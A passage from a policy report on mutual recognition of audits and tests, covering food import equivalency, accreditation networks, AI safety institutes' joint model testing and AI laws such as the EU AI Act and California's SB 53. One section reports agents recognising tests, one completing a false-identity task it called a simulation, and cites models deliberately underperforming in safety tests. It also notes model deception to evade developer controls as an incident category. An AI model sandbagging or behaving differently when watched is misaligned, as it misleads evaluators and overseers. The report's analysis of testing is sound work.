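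The USDA Office of Inspector General's September 2017 *Evaluation of Food Safety and Inspection Service's Equivalency Assessments of Exporting Countries* found that similar problems remained. FSIS hadn't followed its own policy when choosing which countries to audit, and its auditors hadn't consistently performed or documented the required procedures. FSIS also lacked an adequate policy for judging changes to individual requirements, and didn't record when or why a plant had lost its eligibility to export. It had put some earlier corrections into an internal manual but left them out of the guidance it issued in 2015.

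FSIS disputed parts of this. It had acknowledged in 2015 that it hadn't audited every eligible country within three years, but called the inspector general's use of that statement misleading because some eligible countries weren't exporting. It also said that it tailored each audit to the country, so some were more detailed than others. The inspector general accepted that audits could differ, but replied that FSIS hadn't consistently recorded why auditors had skipped a procedure. That reply is fair, because without a recorded reason nobody can tell whether an audit was tailored or just incomplete.

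The report is good evidence that the checks behind the rulings were less reliable than FSIS's written procedures suggest. Because the inspector general examined only the oversight, the report doesn't show whether unsafe meat came in as a result. FSIS agreed to act, and the inspector general accepted its plans on five of the eight recommendations.

Checks also depend on staff and travel budgets. Food Safety News' *Imported food requires country audits and individual inspections of foreign food facilities* (2025) reports that foreign inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fell during the pandemic and were returning to normal until staff cuts interrupted the recovery. The FDA is separate from USDA, and it requires foreign food facilities to register and inspects some of them individually. USDA was still auditing countries and visited Chile in early 2025. Auditing a country's whole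 system takes far fewer visits than inspecting its plants one by one, which helps when budgets fall, but each cancelled visit leaves more plants unchecked.

### Which checks caught problems

Border inspection has the best record in these cases. It revealed the rise in contaminated Australian meat and led to the suspension of raw beef from Brazil, even though inspectors examined only a small share of what arrived. Unlike the other checks, it lets inspectors look at the product itself, so they don't have to trust the foreign government's account of it. The importing country also controls these inspections and can increase them immediately when something goes wrong.

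On-site audits found problems that a border inspector would miss, including the uninspected carcasses at the pig plant. They are also better at showing why something went wrong. But they can be three years apart, and plants know well in advance that the auditors are coming.

Yearly document reviews have the weakest record, as none of the failures described here was first discovered through one. Insiders, including Lehman, the Australian inspectors' union and, in a sense, the Brazilian police, reported several of them. Insiders' claims need checking, but an importing country that lets foreign inspectors report problems to it directly would get information it can't get from a questionnaire.

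All these methods are better for finding a bad plant than for showing whether two systems are equally safe. Suppose 0.12% of samples under the old system contain *Salmonella*, as FSIS reported for the conventional Australian plants, and the new system doubles that rate. It would take about 20,000 samples from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial periods and the 19 weeks after the second trial produced 1,059 samples from the new system.

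The available figures therefore don't show whether the Australian system is as safe as the one it replaced. They rule out a disaster at the trial plant, but not a doubling of a small risk. The refusal counts, audit reports and trial data also don't include the number of people who became ill from imported meat, which is what the level of protection is meant to limit. The same problem applies to an AI agent that makes a dangerous error once in a thousand conversations. A regulator could declare two sets of AI rules equivalent after a trial of a few hundred conversations with no dangerous errors, and agents under one set could still make such errors twice as often as agents under the other.

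## When to accept another body's audits and tests

A hospital can accept another body's audits and tests without accepting its rules. To do this safely, the hospital needs to know whether the body is competent and whether it checked the right things. Accreditation mainly helps the hospital judge competence.

### How accreditation bodies evaluate one another

Accreditation bodies evaluate certification bodies. They also form joint teams to assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. A body that passes can sign a recognition arrangement, under which the signatories accept one another's accreditations, so a Korean certificate should be as credible in London as a British one.

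Until the end of 2025 there were two world networks: the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), mainly for certification, and ILAC, mainly for laboratories. They merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand. It began full operations on 1 January 2026, with one arrangement for everything the earlier two had covered (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*). The old marks remain valid during the transition. NATA, Australia's accreditation body, expects less duplication and faster decisions (*Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters*, 2026). The merger could be useful for AI because audits of a company's management and laboratory tests of its agent now fall under one network.

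Regional groups organise much of the peer evaluation. Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (2025) reports having 222 evaluators and technical experts. Its list of activities includes audits of AI management systems, along with FSSC 22000, GLOBALG.A.P.'s farm standard and several BRCGS standards.

A buyer can take a signatory's mark to mean that a competent and impartial body did the audit, but not that the scheme is strict. The mark also doesn't give a foreign body legal authority to assess systems under the EU's AI Act.

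Peer evaluation is probably a good way to find an incompetent accreditation body, because the evaluators do the same job and know the usual shortcuts. It's less likely to expose a weakness that all the bodies share. Evaluators may also be lenient with a body that will later evaluate their own.

### How far accreditation reaches AI

UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* explains that ISO/IEC 42006 supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with AI-specific requirements, including technical competence, for audits against ISO/IEC 42001. This makes sense because an auditor with long experience in quality systems may know how to run an interview but not how to recognise a poor procedure for validating a model.

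UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, piloted its process. In September 2025, it reported that seven certification bodies were close to finishing and 12 more were applying. Its assessors were watching audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. The British body BSI was the first to gain accreditation. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, so CEPA's date of January 2026 is too late. Another of the seven, ISOQAR, was accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The pilot has ended, and applications remain open.

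BSI also has accreditation for the same standard from the Dutch and American accreditation bodies, and advertises that it was the first in the world to hold all three (BSI, 2026). If every buyer relied on the recognition arrangement, the second and third accreditations would add very little. BSI presumably expects some customers to prefer a mark they already know. A formal recognition arrangement can therefore leave duplicate work in place, even among the accreditation bodies that designed it.

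The arrangement doesn't cover AIUC-1, because AIUC approves its own audit firms. If a supplier hired Schellman, one of the seven certification bodies in the UKAS pilot, to audit it against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, only the ISO/IEC 42001 audit would come under an accreditation body that others have evaluated. Schellman's auditors may be just as good at the AIUC-1 audit, but a foreign buyer would have to rely on AIUC's judgment of that.

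UKAS has also helped set up the AIQI Consortium, a group of accreditation bodies, certification bodies, standards organisations and researchers. Smith, who chairs it, says it wants to support mutual recognition of AI certifications and harmonised approaches to testing, but it has not yet achieved these aims.

### Why the UK started with individual auditors

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and describes the quality of their services as unclear. The government considered three remedies:

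- certifying or registering individual professionals;
- certifying the processes that firms use, such as a method for auditing bias;
- accrediting the firms.

It chose to start with the professionals because it judged the market "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from accrediting firms or certifying processes. Firms' services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and there are few standards to accredit firms against. Certifying a process could also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the process harder to improve later.

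The government supported the UKAS pilot's general direction and thought accredited certification of firms' management systems might be the most feasible way to improve their quality in the near term. It described a regulated industry body for AI assurance professionals, not accreditation, as "premature".

Starting by certifying people is reasonable while methods are changing faster than standards. But a certificate for an individual shows what that person knows, and it can't protect an auditor whose employer puts keeping the client first. When the roadmap came out, no UKAS-accredited organisation was certifying people's skills in AI assurance. PECB has since gained UKAS accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors.

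The government has since launched a consortium to prepare for the creation of a profession. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to BCS, the consortium has an initial one-year term to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information auditors need from their clients.

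The work on information may be the most useful for recognition. Assurance firms told the government that they often struggle to get the information they need, partly because clients worry about commercial secrets. A hospital can't judge another auditor's report unless it knows whether the auditor saw the agent's settings and test logs or only the company's policies.

### Lessons from IT security, medicines, devices and minerals

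The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of IT products. A laboratory evaluates a product, a national body issues a certificate, and the other countries in a mutual recognition agreement accept it. The certificates have seven levels, and higher levels require more thorough evaluation. The original agreement of 2000 covered levels 1 to 4.

In 2014 the members of the CCRA, the Common Criteria recognition arrangement, narrowed the range of certificates they accept from one another. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's BSI, the new agreement covers certificates up to level 2 and certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile". Such a profile is a shared set of security requirements for one type of product, accompanied by detailed tests. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records the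 drafters of one profile consulting on changes to individual test activities in late 2025.

The members thus kept automatic recognition for fairly basic evaluations and for those with a common set of tests. A deeper evaluation depends more on the evaluator's judgement, so another country has more reason to do its own. By the same reasoning, a hospital could accept an outside dosing test with fixed questions and agreed scoring, but would be wise to look much harder at a report from someone who spent a week trying to break the agent.

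The Common Criteria agreement doesn't require every member to do evaluations. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts certificates but doesn't issue them. Recognition doesn't make the first certificate cheap, however. The UK roadmap cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms gave up because of the cost.

The medicines agreement between the United States and the EU shows how long regulators can take to rely on each other. In 1998 they agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the FDA acknowledges that they never fully put this into practice. They amended the agreement in 2017, and this time each side assessed the other's inspectors.

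The FDA, which regulates medicines as well as food, started by observing European countries' audits of one another's inspectorates. By March 2017 it had observed 14 of these audits, including one of Sweden's inspectorate by Norway and the UK, according to BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other’s GMP Inspections*. The FDA didn't require European inspectors to use its own procedures.

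The EU had to assess only one American agency, the FDA, and approved it in June 2017. EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) reports that the FDA had to assess every EU country and had confirmed eight when the new arrangement began operating that November. The FDA finished with Slovakia in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA spent five years on the assessments.

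When the US and the EU extended their mutual recognition agreement to veterinary medicines in 2023, approval for human medicines didn't carry over. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency has completed its assessments of all 27 EU countries' authorities for human medicines but of only 18 for veterinary ones. AI schemes could likewise assess a body separately for each kind of work, because one that audits management systems well may not be able to test an agent.

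In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditing organisation audits a manufacturer once for regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The audit covers an international quality standard and each country's additional rules, so no country has to give up a requirement. Each regulator then decides what to do with the report. The AI supplier's three customers could share an audit in the same way.

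A body that accepts another's audits should watch some of them, as the FDA did, because a scheme's documents can match a standard better than its practice does. The OECD found this when it compared several industry schemes with its guidance for companies that buy minerals from conflict areas. A crosswalk would have shown only the match on paper.

### How a top-up audit works

Digital identity companies, which verify people's identities online, face different rules in the UK and the EU. In 2024 two certification bodies, one in Manchester and one in Madrid, agreed to use each other's work. Biometric Update's *Conformity assessment deal links UK, EU firms* reports that a company with an EU certificate could apply for a British one with "a simple top-up", and a British-certified company could likewise apply for an EU one.

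The two bodies compared the controls in both sets of rules and found enough overlap to avoid repeating everything, but not enough for automatic recognition. For example, the EU's rules are more technical, while the British rules focus more on users' experience and privacy. An auditor who accepts the other body's certificate still has to check these differences.

A top-up audit saves less time than the amount of overlap suggests, because planning and reporting take as long as they do for a full audit. Suppose a full audit against the invented benchmark of 40 requirements takes 12 days, with two days for planning and reporting and a quarter of a day for each requirement. The supplier's existing certificate fully covers 26 requirements, or 65%. The other 14 take 3.5 days. Those that are partly covered still take a quarter of a day each, because the auditor has to work out where the earlier audit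 stopped. With planning and reporting, the top-up takes 5.5 days, which is 54% less than the full audit.

The deal between the two companies relied on rules that neither controlled. The UK government's *UK digital identity and attributes trust framework gamma (0.4)* (2025) records that the British rules became statutory on 1 December 2025. According to the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes' *Digital verification at scale* (2026), only BSI and the Kantara Initiative could certify services against them by July 2026, so the Manchester body in the deal could not. A supplier planning to use a top-up therefore needs to check that the body offering it can still issue the certificate.

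The list of differences also has to be current. When the British rules moved from beta to gamma, certified companies asked the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes for a list of the changes. The office refused, and its explanation, *Why we haven’t provided a gap analysis for beta to gamma uplifts* (2025), has the heading "There are no shortcuts to gamma uplift". It didn't give the certification bodies a list either.

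If a scheme owner publishes a list of changed clauses, a company that reads only those may not notice that a new definition has altered the meaning of an old clause. But without an official list, every certification body has to write its own, and two of them may disagree about what a top-up should cover. It would be better for the scheme owner to publish the list and still require the auditor to read the whole new text.

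### Why three institutes scored the same model differently

A test result looks easier to reuse than an audit report because it is often a single number, while the report includes the auditor's reasoning. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public tests on one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same results. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports the comparison.

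| Institute | School maths, first result | School maths, corrected | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The first maths scores (the percentage of correct answers) from Singapore and the United States were 6.5 points apart, even though both had given the model the same worked examples. The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to how the software picked out the model's final answer. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by more than six points, although the model had not changed.

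Even the corrected results could lead to different decisions. If a buyer required 95%, the model would pass in Singapore and the United States and fail in the UK, although the UK's margin of error was 0.6 points either way. A scheme that accepts outside results needs a rule for scores this close to the pass mark, such as a repeat test.

The reading scores (F1, out of 100) differ because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving the instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. All three results are legitimate. The American score is better evidence of what the model can do with expert help, while the British score better reflects what an ordinary user might get. A hospital would want a test that uses the same instructions as its own agent.

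The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has turned some of this into guidance for outside testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers always score answers the same way when they compare models. How far they should standardise prompts depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, each model may need different prompts. It also recommends that testers check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

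The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, deliberate attacks on a system's safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which together make up most of the testing the hospital needs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will give particular attention to agents next.

### Tests of agents are harder to reuse

The network ran two more joint exercises in 2025. The first was mainly about languages, and members translated more than 6,000 prompts for it (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The second, in July, was about agents. It tested two models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

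People graded the agents' behaviour, and so did two other AI models. The AI judges disagreed with the people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The same agent could therefore pass at one laboratory and fail at another that used a different judge.

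People also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. A hospital might consider that normal, while a bank might not. The hospital has to find out how the tester answered such questions before it accepts the score.

The other half of the exercise tested hacking skills with puzzles in which an agent has to find hidden text. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The agents could still have solved many of the affected tasks another way, so the faults don't explain every failure. But because failing a test of dangerous skills is taken as a sign of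 safety, a faulty test can make a model seem safer than it is.

Similarly, agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks half finished, and the Canadian team concluded that the agents couldn't operate the tools in that language. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it, so reusing an old result of this kind for a newer model would be dangerous.

The number of times each task was run also matters. On one set of 79 puzzles, one of two models solved 45 on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 39. The uncertainty about the overall success rate stopped falling after about five attempts. The results on fraud and leaks came from a single run of each task, so they are weak evidence about any particular task.

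Some differences between testers mattered much less. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on overall success, and doubling the amount of text it could process added almost nothing. More randomness in the output made one of the two models worse, though the detailed results and the summary differ on which one. These findings cover only two models and may not apply to others, but they suggest that laboratories don't have to match every setting before comparing results.

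The joint exercises are weaker evidence of agreement between countries than the number of participants suggests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked at what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while many others translated tasks or graded answers. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, though Kenya wrote new fraud tasks. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks for everyone, so those results can't show whether nine institutes working separately would have reached the same scores. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise.

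### Models that recognise a test

Some agents noticed that the situation wasn't real. One agent, asked to create a false identity and apply for an American social security number, complied but described the task as a simulation and advised responsible use. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other, or about 1% and 3% of the tasks. The true figures could be higher, because an agent can notice a test without mentioning it.

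The unrealistic tools caused much of this, and better ones would help. For example, the simulated version of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept ordinary search commands.

A model that recognises a test may behave worse than usual because it thinks no one will be harmed, as in the false identity case. It may also behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform deliberately in safety tests. If a model does this, a low score on a hacking test is poor evidence that it can't hack.

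This makes it harder to decide how much testers should publish. Others can't check a result without details of the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, argues that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. But if developers can get the questions, they can train on them, and a model may learn to recognise the format. NAAIMES therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private.

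Laboratories could all run a public set of questions on the same model, as the three institutes did with school maths, and look for the cause of any large differences in their results. Each would then use private questions for the actual assessment. Agreement on the public set would give a hospital some reason to trust a laboratory's results on the private questions without seeing those questions.

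Two laboratories may get the same result because the agent recognised both times that it was being tested. The hospital can check for this by comparing the test results with records of the agent's behaviour in ordinary use. If the agent made no dosing errors in 2,000 test questions but pharmacists correct one of its doses every week, the hospital should stop relying on the test, however many laboratories got the same result.

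## What AI law lets regulators accept from others

A regulator can accept another body's rules or audits only as far as the law allows, and AI laws so far allow little of this. The main clauses that allow it are in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, a 2025 California law on developers of the most capable models. Each clause sets its own legal test, and most have had no practical effect yet.

| Clause | What the regulator can accept | Legal test | Position in December 2026 |
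|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 40 | Conformity with a European standard | The Official Journal has cited the standard, and it covers the requirement | One standard cited |
| AI Act, Article 2(13) | Product safety law in place of parts of the Act | "equivalent or higher level of protection", with no reduction overall | Commission decisions due by August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 42(3) | Compliance with the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products | The system meets that law's conditions | In force, but the duty it satisfies starts later |
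| AI Act, Article 39 | Assessors from outside the EU | An agreement with the EU, plus the Act's requirements for assessors or an equivalent | Apparently no agreement on AI |
| SB 53 | Federal rules on reporting incidents | "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's | Apparently unused |

### The legal effect of EN 18286

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The presumption begins when the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, which can be months after the standards body publishes it.

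According to a European Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if the result is positive, adopts a decision to publish its reference in the Official Journal. This public check matters because standards bodies are private, and without it companies could help decide what their own legal duties mean. AI providers and certification bodies, for example, helped draft EN 18286, the standard for quality management under the Act.

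EN 18286 had not reached this stage by late July 2026, although BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, describes it as "providing presumption of conformity". Slides that Naderi and colleagues presented for BSI two days earlier list the standard as "not yet cited in the OJEU" (the Official Journal). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also describes the citation as expected later in the year. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation, made through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, to 14 October, 12 weeks after the press release.

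BSI's claim is now correct for the requirements that EN 18286 covers. But the presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, so a certificate is only evidence that the supplier follows it.

The presumption has little practical value yet, because the duty it relates to hasn't started. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still developing the other standards. Partly for this reason, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

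Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European public body in the example could therefore lawfully use an agent in 2029 that has never been through the Act's assessment. Replacing the agent's model might count as a significant change and end the exemption early.

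### When other EU laws count

Article 2(13) of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, is the closest thing in AI law to the rulings on foreign meat inspection, although here both sets of rules are the EU's own. For AI in products that already have safety laws, the Commission can limit a requirement of the Act where the product law gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that this "does not reduce the overall level of protection". The second condition is a useful safeguard because several concessions that each look harmless can together weaken the system.

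The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers, and the European Parliament or the Council can block its decisions. If the hospital's agent counts as a medical device, device law already requires its maker to manage risks to patients, so the Commission can compare those rules with AI Act rules that have much the same purpose. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Device law probably has less that corresponds to the Act's requirement to check training data for bias, so the Commission would find it harder to justify dropping that requirement.

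For cybersecurity, legislators made the judgement themselves. An AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is "deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. If the declaration left out attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, the system would presumably still not meet some of them.

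The July amendment also accepts some assessors before they have qualified under the AI Act. A notified body designated under a product safety law can check the AI requirements for products covered by that law if authorities have already assessed certain aspects of its independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This should reduce the shortage of assessors, but some, such as a body that has long assessed infusion pumps, may have little experience with language models.

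Full designation will be more specific. A new annex gives separate codes to types of product, three biometric uses and types of technology. Generative AI has its own code, while agents fall under the code for emerging technologies. An authority can therefore approve a body to assess medical devices that use simple machine learning without approving it to assess the hospital's agent.

### Assessors from outside the EU

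The AI Act applies to suppliers whether or not they are established in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An American supplier may therefore need a European assessment that its usual auditor has no authority to perform.

Article 39, however, allows assessors established in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies. They must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". The Act's explanation of this policy, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 127*, is slightly stricter, since it refers to foreign assessors meeting the applicable requirements and doesn't mention an equivalent. The article prevails because a recital can help to interpret a law but can't override it.

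Under the recital, the Commission should also "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements, but Article 39 has no effect until a negotiation succeeds. The EU has older agreements with several countries on goods such as telecoms equipment, but none appears to cover assessments under the AI Act. The medicines agreement with the United States took 21 years to work fully for human medicines, so a supplier shouldn't count on an early agreement for AI.

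A foreign body can qualify through an EU country. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had given it temporary accreditation to assess biometric AI systems. BSI is British but has a Dutch subsidiary that already works as a notified body for medical devices. After accreditation, a national authority still has to designate the assessor and notify the Commission.

An agreement under Article 39 would also have a limited effect, mainly opening work on biometric systems and regulated products to foreign assessors. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently involves outside assessors only for biometrics. A supplier whose agent helps a public body decide who gets welfare benefits would assess its own system, so there would be no foreign audit to accept.

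### Incident reports in California and New York

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting rules "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and California treats it as compliant as long as it follows them.

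The clause is narrow but well designed. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules and then breaks them also breaks California's law. The office must withdraw a designation if the federal rules stop qualifying, which addresses the problem of rulings that stay in force after the facts behind them change. The weakness is that federal rules can qualify without requiring reports to go to California, so the state could learn less about incidents than it does now.

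The office appears not to have used this power, and it has had little federal law to apply it to. By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals on frontier AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, shows how difficult a designation could be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm, so it would cover some near misses that the state laws leave out. But it omits cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include.

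A crosswalk would class these definitions as intersecting, because the federal one is stricter on near misses and weaker on deception. California's office would have to decide whether the federal definition is still "substantially equivalent" overall. It would be unwise to let the stricter treatment of near misses offset the weaker treatment of deception, because a developer that catches its model deceiving it may hold the only evidence, and under the federal definition alone it might not have to tell anyone. The office could safely designate the federal rules only if developers still had to report deception to California as a top-up. SB 53 deems a developer compliant "to the extent" that it meets the designated rules, and it isn't clear that this wording allows a top-up.

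New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shares these definitions with SB 53 but gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's and more lenient than New York's. A designation by California's office also has no force in New York, so a developer could satisfy California with a federal report and still have to file another one in New York.

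### Whether federal law would replace state rules

Congress could make such rulings unnecessary by pre-empting (overriding) the state laws. California can withdraw a designation if the federal rules get weaker, but it couldn't undo pre-emption.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the June draft could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but argues that its sweeping pre-emption of state law makes it "net-negative as written". That objection is strongest if the federal rules turn out weak or Congress is slow to update them, because the states could no longer fill the gap.

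The three proposals of late 2026 take a different approach. Transformer reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that none would override stronger state laws. Developers would have to meet both the federal minimum and any stricter state rule, which would duplicate work unless states chose to accept compliance with federal law as compliance with their own. SB 53's clause would let California do so for incident reports but not for the safety documents the law also requires.

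The proposals differ in how much a state could accept. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a state with binding standards would have nothing comparable to accept. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A state could reasonably use the evidence behind that approval even if it made its own decision.

Some supporters of an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act wanted private bodies to do much of the checking. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that the government can rely on. Competition would be risky if developers chose and paid their own verifiers, as Gujarat's factories did. Freedman also wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. This accountability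 would help with frequent harms but much less with rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier could go years without one.

### One safety framework for Europe and California

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit the most serious risks from their models. SB 53 requires one from large frontier developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for one from companies that sign its safety chapter.

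The code has a weaker legal effect than EN 18286. A developer can rely on it to show compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the European Union confirmed in July 2026 that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Only a harmonised standard can grant that presumption, and according to the European Parliament, the Commission hadn't requested one for general-purpose models by October.

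A developer could write one framework for both authorities, but it would have to follow the more demanding text on each point.

| Subject | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
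| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Developer describes its approach |
| Responsibility within the company | Four defined responsibilities | Developer describes its internal governance |
| Who receives the framework | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public, with some redactions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

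The most important difference, shown in the rows on evaluators and responsibility, is that California's SB 53 often requires a developer to describe what it does, while the EU code sets out what it should do. A developer could satisfy SB 53 by accurately describing a modest programme of outside testing and still fall short of the code. Someone who compared only the subjects covered would mark these requirements as equal.

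The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer's framework must describe who holds each responsibility, and those people must get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A framework that met these rules would probably satisfy California's broader requirement to describe internal governance, but one written for California might well not satisfy the EU.

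SB 53 creates a less obvious obstacle by making large developers comply with their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer adds the EU's more detailed commitments to its California framework, the state's attorney general can penalise it for breaking them. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a shorter framework for California and a fuller one for the AI Office. That would be a pity, because the public would see only the shorter one and perhaps a summary of the other.

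Even if the developer used a single document for both, the AI Office and California would each judge it under their own law. California also couldn't designate the EU's incident rules, however strict they are, because SB 53 lets it designate only federal documents. A developer with a serious incident in both places would have to report it twice, on different timetables.

### Crosswalks and plans to cooperate

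Singapore has done some of the most practical work on aligning AI assurance frameworks. Its government and NIST jointly mapped AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and Singapore has published a crosswalk between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001.

The crosswalks don't oblige anyone to accept a company's AI Verify results. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 can still ask for more than an AI Verify report contains. NIST doesn't certify companies against its framework, so there is no NIST certificate to accept.

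Many countries also have little in place yet that another country could recognise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

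Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. The assessment is also only an indirect guide to which countries could take part in mutual recognition, because it measures general readiness and would miss arrangements that governments keep confidential. But weakness in testing and verification is a bigger obstacle to recognition than a lack of institutions. A country with a new AI agency but no competent laboratory could sign an agreement quickly, and its partners would then accept results from laboratories that couldn't test an agent properly.

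The report recommends coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". This aim is reasonable, and the joint tests by the AI safety institutes showed how much work it involves. The recommendation leaves every regulator free to repeat another's tests, as do Singapore's crosswalks and the EU's instruction to seek agreements.

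## A worked design for recognising AI schemes

Buyers can start recognising AI schemes without waiting for new laws, as food retailers did with their own schemes in 2007. The design below is invented for illustration, as are any numbers without a source.

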